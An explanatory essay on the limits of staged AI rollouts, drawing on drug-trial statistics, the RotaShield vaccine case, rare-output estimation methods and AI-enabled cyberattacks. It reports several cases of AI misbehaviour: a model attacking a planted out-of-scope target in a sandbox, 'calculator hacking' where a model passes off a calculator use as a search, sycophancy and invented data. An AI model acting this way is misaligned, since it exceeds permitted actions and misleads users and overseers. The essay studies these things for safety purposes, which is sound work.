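# Harms that limited AI rollouts cannot detect: slow, diffuse, rare and irreversible effects

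## What a limited rollout is and what it can observe

In a limited rollout, a product's maker releases it to a restricted group of people for a restricted time before releasing it to everyone. Software companies have long done this, and companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, now do it too. The maker gives a new version to a few people, watches what happens, and then either widens access or rolls back, which means withdrawing the version and restoring the earlier one. Each stage of the rollout has its own number of users, duration and rule for moving on or back.

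If something goes wrong in an early stage of a rollout, it affects perhaps a thousand people instead of several hundred million, and the maker can fix it before the rest get access. This works for many faults, but much less well for harms that are very uncommon, take years to develop, spread from users to other people, or cannot be undone. How much an early stage with no apparent problems should reassure anyone about these harms depends on what that stage can observe.

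### From internal testing to general release

Companies differ in the number and order of their stages. OpenAI described its own in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it wrote after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that had passed them. Staff run offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Internal experts talk to the model at length, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations, most of which concern direct harm by a malicious user, can block a launch. Red-teamers inside and outside the company also try to make the most capable models misbehave.

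Members of the public use the model only after that, in a small A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. If the results look good, OpenAI gives the new version to a growing share of users until everyone has it. OpenAI also planned to add, in some cases, an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback before launch.

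Artificial settings can stand in for some of those users. In a sandbox, a closed computer environment, testers give the model a task and see whether it breaks the rules. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the flagship model it released in September 2026, describes one such test. Staff took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding test equipment. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from Astra's result because the test involved two planted services in one unusual kind of task.

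A newer method replays real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that ChatGPT users had held with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counted the known kinds. After release, the team ran the same count on real traffic to check how accurate the simulation's forecast had been.

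The simulation predicted real rates fairly well, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. OpenAI also cautions against expecting the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

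A further limit, which matters more for slow harms, is that the replay regenerates only a single reply. The person in the transcript has already written their messages, so the new model cannot persuade them of anything or make them dependent on it, and effects that build up in a user over weeks cannot appear. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but those estimates measured how often the model misbehaves, not what happens to users.

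### The rollout of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at that level in *Path to Astra*, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while strengthening safeguards.

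The stages began inside the company. Before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment evaluations and then go through a period of restricted internal use. Monitoring software paged staff who could stop a task. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI treated this result as a signal about internal risk and not as a direct measure of safety for the public, because work inside the company differs from work outside it.

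OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra outside the company on 3 September. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access got it first. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model "over the coming days" to paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers. This general version will find and patch security flaws in code, but it refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. A small group of alpha testers could use the model for advanced cyber work, and access for more defenders would follow through a tier called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI has since added a tier called Daybreak Red. ETV Bharat (2026) reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* that on 5 November OpenAI offered a separate security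 model to selected customers in that tier.

Holding back the cyber features is access control, which protects people whether or not anyone learns from it. The few days between giving access to the first organisations and to the paying public could also serve as a test, though a very short one, and the staging had other purposes too. Semafor (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported that businesses came first so that they could address vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) added that the limited start would let OpenAI scale up its computing capacity. A few days is long enough to notice an outage or a popular trick for getting round the model's refusals, but too short to learn what a year of daily use does to a person.

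### Five settings

It helps to think of a stage as a measuring instrument. Whoever designs it has to choose five settings:

- how many people use the system
- how long the stage lasts
- which people take part
- which outcomes the developer records
- whether the developer can reverse the release

A rollout stage's exposure, the amount of use the developer can observe, is the number of users multiplied by time. Suppose 10,000 people use a new chatbot for one week, which is about 192 user-years. If each of them has five conversations a day, the stage produces 350,000 conversations, and a fault that occurs once in every thousand will appear about 350 times. If the fault is a crash or a garbled answer, users notice at once and some complain. The developer can compare these users with people still on the old version, find the cause and roll back. Failures that are frequent, fast and visible to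 users should rarely remain after a limited rollout.

Ten thousand people using a system for a week and 192 people using it for a year produce about the same number of user-years. The two rollouts are roughly equivalent for catching a crash, but the one-week rollout provides no relevant exposure for a harm that takes six months of use to develop, however many people join it.

### Four kinds of harm

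A rollout to a small number of people can easily miss rare harms. If a chatbot contributed to one additional suicide a year among every 100,000 users, the one-week stage above would have about one chance in 500 of including a single case. Large AI services can detect rarer harms by including more people, since 1% of a service with 500 million users is five million people. But a stage that large would also expose five million people to the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

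The choice of users can further limit what a rollout observes. Company staff and vetted security firms are unlikely to include someone in a psychotic crisis or someone planning an attack. A stage limited to these users may have almost no chance of detecting a harm that is fairly common among later users. Large samples also have gaps. The replay study drew on about 1.3 million conversations, but Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, Enterprise accounts and any conversation with an attached file. They also used only traffic from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

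A short rollout misses slow harms, such as when a lonely person comes to rely on a chatbot and lets their friendships lapse over a year or two. A developer who wanted to study a year of use would struggle to find a version that stayed the same for that long, because the product keeps changing. By its own count, OpenAI made five major updates to the GPT-4o model in roughly its first year in ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks. The pace was even quicker with Astra. On 29 September, less than four weeks after launch, OpenAI added a section to the system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

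Limited rollouts miss diffuse harms for a different reason. An A/B test compares people who have the new version with people who do not, and it assumes that what the first group does will not affect the second. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. For example, if many job applicants write their letters with AI, employers may stop trusting letters, which hurts applicants who never used the system as well as those who did. The difference between the two groups can then be close to zero even though both are worse off. Adding more users of the same kind does not help, because the comparison itself is flawed.

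The last kind is irreversible harm, which moving back a stage cannot undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, and no rollback will retrieve it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 partly for this reason. Models that stay on a company's own servers are easier to withdraw, but withdrawing one does not reverse the harm to a person who has already acted on its bad medical advice.

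The choice of which outcomes to record can also hide a harm of any kind. A user who is growing dependent on a flattering chatbot may well click thumbs-up and come back more often, so the developer would count the harm as a success. Nobody sets up a measurement for a harm they have not thought of. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that tests before release can identify certain classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave in complex social settings. It adds that audits of large-scale effects often require longitudinal analysis, meaning measurements repeated over a long period. This is a position paper, so it offers an argument rather than a finding about how many harms developers have missed.

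One harm can belong to several kinds. If people who draft everything with AI gradually lost the ability to write unaided, that harm would be slow. It would become diffuse once schools and employers adjusted their standards to it, and it might be very hard to reverse if enough people never learned the skill. A pandemic that someone engineered with a model's help would be both rare and irreversible.

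### Drug trials and Collingridge's dilemma

Drug trials had this problem long before AI. According to the US Food and Drug Administration, a new drug is typically tested first on 20 to 100 people, then on up to several hundred, then on 300 to 3,000, with a fourth phase of study after approval. Three thousand patients may be enough to show that a drug works, but they are far too few to reveal a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000, which is one reason regulators keep collecting reports after a drug is on sale.

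AI developers release systems to progressively larger groups, somewhat as drug trials do, but they have adopted little else from drug trials. A drug trial's protocol fixes in advance which outcomes count and how long doctors will follow each patient, and a regulator decides whether the drug may go on sale. In an AI rollout, the developer usually makes all of those choices itself and can revise them halfway through.

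David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, firms, workers and habits have adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge therefore advised decision-makers to prefer options that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong.

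A limited rollout is an attempt to get around this dilemma by learning, while the product is still easy to control, some of what usually becomes known only later. This works for crashes, but a small early stage cannot reveal a harm that arises only when most of a profession or school system uses the product, because the harm does not exist yet.

### The case for iterative deployment

Developers have a good argument for releasing successive systems in steps and learning from each one, which is usually called iterative deployment. People use a product in ways that nobody in a laboratory would have thought to test. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its evaluations would not catch everything, and said that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. It also described a change that no set of test questions would have revealed, which was that many more people were using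 ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

Use also improves later tests. The replay method needs real conversations, which exist only because earlier models were released to the public. Calculator hacking, the one new form of misalignment that the researchers identified in the ChatGPT traffic they analysed, gave them a real case for checking that their audit would have caught the problem before release. OpenAI likewise says that it based Astra's public monitoring system on the one it had used internally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition also gives people and institutions time to understand the technology and adapt to it, which a single large release after years of secrecy would not.

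Slow and diffuse harms strengthen part of the case for limited rollouts. No amount of laboratory testing will reveal what a technology does to friendships or the job market, so people have to use it before anyone can know. The weak point is the inference that wider access is safe because nothing went wrong in this stage. That inference is sound only if the harm in question would have appeared among these users, within this time, in something the developer was recording, and while the developer could still act on it. A fault that occurs in one conversation out of a thousand easily meets these conditions. For the other harms, a developer would have to show case by case that the conditions are met, and a stage of a few days provides very little evidence.

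## Rare harms: how many users a test would need

Rare harms are the easiest of the four kinds to reason about, because simple probability is enough to calculate the chance that a rollout stage of a given size will include at least one case.

### The chance of seeing a single case

Suppose that a chatbot harms a fraction p of its users soon after they start using it. Any one user then escapes harm with probability 1 − p. If what happens to one user has no bearing on the next, all n users in a stage escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one case is whatever remains:

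1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chatbot harms 1 user in 100,000, a stage with 10,000 testers has about a 10% chance of including a case. In a very large service with, say, 1.2 billion users, the same rate means 12,000 people harmed. A developer who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one case before general release would need about 300,000 testers.

The developer does not know p, but if nobody in the stage came to harm, it can work out how high p could plausibly be. Analysts usually find the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time and treat anything higher as implausible. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact upper limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials. With more than about 30 people, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

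Statisticians call this the rule of three. It first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug regulators now expect companies to apply it to side effects that never occurred in their trials.

Zero cases among 10,000 testers therefore leaves an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, or 360,000 people out of 1.2 billion. The true figure may well be zero. Treating the upper bound as an estimate can cause problems in medicine. Under regulatory guidance, companies use the rule of three to calculate the official frequency of a side effect that turns up only after a drug is on sale. If the drug's trials were small, that frequency can be well above the real one.

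The bound also holds only if the developer hears about every case. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting it were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. Suppose the chatbot's developer would learn of only one case in ten, because most injured users stop logging in. The 10,000 testers would then provide only as much evidence as 1,000 testers with full reporting, and a test with no reported cases would be compatible with 3.6 million cases among 1.2 billion users.

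### Telling extra cases from ordinary ones

All this assumes that a single case would be enough to alert the developer. It would be for a harm with no other cause, such as a chatbot giving out a user's bank details. But suicide, psychosis and divorce happened at a steady rate long before chatbots existed. If the developer should have expected one case among 10,000 testers anyway, seeing one doesn't show that the chatbot caused it.

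Researchers planned a safety study of 1,250 emergency patients given methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller. If none had liver problems, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But as *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* explains, the researchers expected some patients to have liver problems whatever painkiller they received, so they added comparison groups who had not taken the drug.

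Comparing two groups takes far more people than spotting one case. Let r₀ be the background rate, meaning how often the harm occurs among similar people who do not use the new system, and r₁ the rate among those who do. Both are in cases per user-year. A standard approximation for the number of user-years each group needs is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₁ − r₀)²

The developer chooses the two z values according to how much certainty it wants. Setting z₁ to 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the groups do not really differ. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. With these values, the first term is about 7.85.

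If the background rate is 25 cases per 100,000 people a year and a chatbot raises it by 20%, to 30, the formula gives about 1.7 million user-years per group. With that much exposure, the comparison group would have about 430 cases and the chatbot group about 520. Chance alone makes the gap between two such counts vary by around 30, so a gap of nearly 90 stands out. With a tenth of the exposure, the counts would be about 43 and 52, and the gap would be too small to distinguish from chance.

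A two-week stage provides one twenty-sixth of a user-year per person, so it would need about 45 million people in each group. The table gives the same calculation for other increases, assuming the effect begins as soon as people start using the chatbot.

| Increase over a background rate of 25 per 100,000 | Extra cases a year among 1.2 billion users | User-years needed per group | People needed per group in a two-week stage |
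|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30,000 | 6.6 million | 170 million |
| 20% | 60,000 | 1.7 million | 45 million |
| 50% | 150,000 | 310,000 | 8.2 million |
| 100% | 300,000 | 94,000 | 2.5 million |

Halving the size of the increase roughly quadruples the exposure a test needs, because the formula squares the difference between the rates. A large test could detect a chatbot that doubled the rate, but almost no conceivable rollout stage would reveal one that raised it by a tenth, even though that increase would cause 30,000 extra cases a year.

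A rate of 25 per 100,000 is realistic for new cases of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that some people have linked to heavy chatbot use. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders* reports 31.2 new cases per 100,000 person-years in eastern England. At that rate, detecting a 20% increase would take about 1.4 million user-years per group. Even with 631 cases in roughly two million person-years, the English estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 28.9 to 33.7.

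The background rate also varies widely from place to place. *The incidence of non-affective psychotic disorders in low and middle-income countries* collected rates for all psychotic disorders in Brazil, India, Nigeria and South Africa, which ranged from 15.8 in São Paulo to 45.9 in Chengalpattu, India. A slightly different mix of testers could therefore produce a 20% difference from a published national figure, so a developer needs a random comparison group, not a national figure, to detect a 20% increase.

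The largest AI services could in principle test on enough users. Everyone still using the old version can serve as the comparison group, and if that group is very large, the new version's group needs only about 940,000 user-years to reveal a 20% increase in psychosis. One per cent of 1.2 billion users is 12 million people, who would supply that much exposure in about a month. By then, a version that raised the rate by 20% would have caused nearly 50 extra cases, compared with 60,000 a year after general release, so the limited rollout would be worth running.

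But for a service of this size, the number of users is less of an obstacle than the lack of follow-up on their health. The developer would have to know who had become psychotic, and its usage data contain no diagnoses. Even if it had perfect medical records, a month is a short time for someone to develop a psychotic illness and see a doctor about it.

### RotaShield

The best-known rare harm to get through a careful test came from RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. The United States licensed the vaccine in August 1998, and some vaccinated infants soon developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another. Most recover fully with prompt treatment, but some need surgery.

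The trials had contained a hint of this. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention pooled 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines. According to its *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, 5 of the 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, compared with 1 of the 4,633 who received a placebo. The State of Oregon gave the p-value for that difference as 0.67, meaning a harmless vaccine would produce a gap at least as large about two times in three. The manufacturer listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible side effect, and doctors began vaccinating.

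Later investigations put the risk at one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself before licensing. By the formula at the start of this section, a trial of that size had a 50% to 75% chance of including at least one case that the vaccine caused. Proving that the vaccine had caused it would have been far harder, and the trials were not designed to do that.

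The first evidence after licensing was weak. By July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 cases of intussusception among vaccinated infants to the national reporting system. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* used New York hospital records, which showed a background rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, to calculate that 14 to 16 vaccinated infants would have developed the condition by chance in the week after a dose. The reports included only 11 such cases among infants vaccinated by the start of June, which, taken at face value, was no more than would be expected if the vaccine were harmless.

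CDC was worried anyway, because doctors report only some of the cases they see. Two follow-up studies, one at a Californian health provider and one in Minnesota, also found more cases than expected soon after vaccination, but neither was large enough to be conclusive. In California, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate among unvaccinated infants, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. Well before it had proof, CDC recommended postponing further doses while it investigated.

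Two larger investigations then found that the risk was 20 to 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose. In October 1999 the government's vaccine advisers withdrew their recommendation and the manufacturer took RotaShield off the market.

The timing of the cases made proof possible. At New York's background rate, 10,000 infants would have about five ordinary cases of intussusception in a year, and one or two extra would be hard to notice. In any given two weeks, the same infants would have about 0.2 ordinary cases, so one or two extra would be a large increase. Doctors also know exactly when an infant received a dose, but there is no such date for a chatbot user. If using a chatbot slightly raised someone's risk of psychosis over several years, the extra cases would be spread out, and investigators would have to detect them among all the ordinary cases from those years.

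### What it took to test the next vaccine

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when RotaShield failed. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how the company designed a trial around this one side effect, intussusception. Companies normally test a new vaccine's safety on 5,000 to 10,000 people before licensing. Merck planned for at least 60,000 infants, with further groups of 10,000 if the results were unclear. Even among 60,000 infants, its statisticians expected only about eight cases if the vaccine was harmless.

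With so few cases, the trial could not show that the vaccine carried no risk. Merck and the regulators agreed instead that the vaccine would pass if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its relative risk was no higher than 10. An independent board examined every confirmed case as it arrived and could recommend stopping the trial if too many had occurred among vaccinated infants. In simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of meeting this stopping criterion, compared with at least 85% for a vaccine with RotaShield's risk profile.

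The trial eventually enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries and took four years. Staff contacted each family on days 7, 14 and 42 after every dose, and lost track of fewer than one infant in a thousand. CDC reports six cases among the 34,837 infants who received RotaTeq and five among the 34,788 who received the placebo. The confidence interval for the relative risk was 0.4 to 6.4. A competing vaccine, Rotarix, was tested in a trial of 63,225 infants, with six cases in the vaccine group and seven in the placebo group.

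Both vaccines turned out to carry a small risk of intussusception. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) reviewed studies from after licensing and reported roughly one to six extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants in some countries. Trials of 60,000 to 70,000 infants had been large enough to exclude a risk like RotaShield's, but too small to exclude this one. Health authorities kept using the vaccines because the benefits were much larger than the risk. One estimate for Mexico was that vaccinating a single year's births with Rotarix would prevent 663 deaths from rotavirus and cause two from intussusception.

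RotaShield might have passed the same comparison in poorer countries. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* acknowledged that the American decision might not suit places where rotavirus killed many more children. But Yen and colleagues note that some developing countries were reluctant to test a vaccine the United States had abandoned, and the studies never took place. After a rare harm is found, someone still has to decide whether the product is worth having.

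Merck could run such a trial because it knew which harm to look for. Intussusception has a clear medical definition, shows up on a scan, and was most likely to occur within days of a dose. All of this was known from the infants RotaShield had injured. The developer of a new chatbot is closer to the position of RotaShield's manufacturer in 1998, with a few thousand testers, perhaps a handful of odd cases, and no particular reason to run a four-year study of any of them.

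### Rare outputs that ordinary tests miss

AI developers have one advantage over vaccine makers, who need infants for their trials. A developer can question a model millions of times without involving anyone, and so can study rare outputs directly. Several researchers have found ways to do this with fewer questions than brute force would require.

A model may refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time, because it picks each word partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testing only one answer can miss. They gave five small, safety-trained open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark, without any of the usual tricks for getting round refusals. They first collected the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word.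 Then they collected 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request and had another model judge which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who asked each question once would have concluded that four of the five models almost never comply. That tester would also have rated Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe, although Llama gave harmful answers to noticeably more requests over 10,000 attempts. These models are much smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots, so the percentages do not apply to those products. By the rule of three, a request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 tries could still produce one up to 3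 times in 10,000.

### Extrapolating to more queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, studied how a developer with a few hundred or a few thousand test queries could predict the worst that would happen over many more. They call a query's probability of producing a bad answer its elicitation probability. This probability is useful even when the model happens to refuse.

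In any collection of queries, most have negligible elicitation probabilities and a few have much higher ones. A larger collection will usually have a higher maximum probability. To find how quickly this maximum rises with the size of the collection, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other extremes. If the scores belong to a common family called Gumbel-tailed distributions, then among high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score increases.

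To make the forecast, the researchers fit that straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set by ordinary least squares, then extend it to find the score that one query in 10,000 or one in 100,000 should exceed. They ignore the other queries because ordinary queries provide little information about extreme ones.

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the straight-line pattern it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 should therefore reach about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%. A developer whose worst test query succeeded about once in 10,000 tries could expect that, among 100,000 queries, one would succeed about once in 60 tries.

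The same approach gives the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment will be bad. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ and the model answers each query once, that chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the formula for a single case, but with a different probability for each query. Jones and colleagues found that the chance can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce a bad answer, because there are many queries.

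To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested versions of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 on them. They made forecasts from small subsets of the queries and compared them with results from much larger ones. Forecasts of the worst result in 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

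Across a wider range of test sizes, including tests of only 100 queries, the new method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates matter most for safety, and the new method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

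A forecast that can be wrong by a factor of ten or more is still more useful than seeing no failures in a test and assuming there will be none. The method also worked on a different kind of problem. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that might turn a model into, say, a sales or medical assistant, and forecast how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of them. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, although multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves when doing real work.

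For most of the misuse tests, the team measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate in a single step. A model could give the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment, which repeatedly sampled full answers and checked them for a relevant keyword, gave similarly accurate forecasts but took far more computing.

The larger worry is the assumption that the test queries and the 90,000 later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could satisfy this by using past traffic or a small beta test. But they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new purposes for a model, and they did not test how such changes affect the forecasts. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. A commercial service may handle billions of queries, and nobody has checked whether the trend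 stays linear at that scale.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The forecasts need good estimates of elicitation probabilities, which brings back the original sampling problem. If a model gives a harmful answer to some query once in 10,000 tries, there is only about a 5% chance of seeing one in 500 tries. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of tries needed with importance sampling, which engineers have long used to estimate the chance of rare failures.

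They first make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, and collect answers from the copy. Each harmful answer then counts for less than one, in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the copy would write a certain answer with probability 0.01 and the original with probability 0.000001, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a case. In symbols, for answers x₁ to xₖ from the copy, the estimate is

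(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where p and q are the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to the answer, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. On average this gives the right result for the original model. Its accuracy depends on how closely the copy's harmful answers resemble the ones the original would give, so the team runs a search to choose the version of the copy that gives the most stable estimates.

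The method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, on small sets of questions designed to invite them. It requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside auditor of a commercial model usually does not. The judging model's mistakes also carry over into the estimates. Angell and colleagues tried the method only on single questions, with models that do not reason at length before answering.

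They also had another model reword the harmful requests 25 ways, without trying to get round the safety training. This often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated probability, for example, went from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A developer who measured only the original wording of a fixed list of questions, however precisely, would have badly misjudged how often users would get harmful answers when asking for the same things in their own words.

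Measuring many wordings helps. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the underlying requests probably appeared in both parts. They therefore tested predictions about new wordings of familiar requests, which are easier to make than predictions about requests nobody had thought of.

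### From a bad answer to an injured person

Both methods forecast what a model will write, but not how many people will be harmed, which also depends on who reads the answer and what they do next. For example, if a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million messages, and the service handles a billion messages a day, it will give about 1,000 dangerous answers a day. If one in ten leads to an injury, that is 100 injuries a day. If one in 100,000 does, it is about four a year. Better sampling can make the estimate of 1,000 more precise, but it can't show what share of dangerous answers lead to injury.

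Some harms can occur without a dangerous answer. A judging model can recognise a recipe for a poison, but a friendly reply to a lonely user contains nothing to flag, even if it is the four-hundredth such reply and the user has stopped seeing anyone else. To find out whether such replies harm people, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with people who did not use the chatbot. They would need enough user-years of data to detect a difference, and more computing power would not reduce the number required.

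## Catastrophic misuse: why early users do not represent later attackers

Catastrophic misuse, unlike a chatbot isolating a lonely user, requires someone who intends harm, such as a person who uses a model to shut down a power grid or start an epidemic. The formula for the chance of seeing at least one case assumes that any tester could be such a person and that the risk stays the same over time. Neither assumption holds for attackers, because developers choose their first users partly to keep attackers out, and attackers who get access later improve with practice.

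### Who gets access first

Suppose one user in ten million would use a new model for a serious attack. A service with 1.2 billion users would then have 120 such people. A rollout stage with 10,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any of them. If the developer instead picked 10,000 employees of banks and software companies, the chance would be close to zero, and it would stay close to zero with a million such employees.

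Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and decided against general release. In April 2026 it gave the model to selected organisations instead. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first outside users, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. These were sensible choices, but a year without attacks by these organisations would not show how often other people would use the model to attack targets such as hospitals. OpenAI's choice of vetted organisations as the first outside users of GPT-6 Astra had the same drawback.

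Vetting can also fail. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them was a third-party contractor. They had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, according to the source cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). A restricted stage can therefore include outsiders, but the developer may not know about them, and so cannot use their behavior as evidence.

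### Attackers learn

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was using Claude Code, a coding agent on general sale, to target about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms "a handful of successful intrusions". By the company's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic then spent ten days investigating the extent of the campaign and banning accounts.

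Only three months earlier, in June 2025, Anthropic had found intrusions in which people still directed the AI closely. A rollout stage that ended that spring could not have revealed a method attackers had not yet developed.

GTG-1002 is a single case, reported by Anthropic, which was investigating the misuse of its own product. The company can see only what people do with Claude, and it cannot know how many campaigns it missed or how many relied on other companies' models. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its results. Espionage against 30 organisations is serious, but it is not a catastrophe. The case shows that a capable attacker can be among the users of a generally available product, but we cannot tell from it how often this happens.

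GTG-1002's methods later spread to other attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, Anthropic was seeing these methods in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and publicly available software reproduced much of what GTG-1002 had built for itself. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are better evidence of how far the methods had spread than of how many people used them.

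A larger collection of cases supports this. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the researchers used only accounts with enough detail to classify. Their score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

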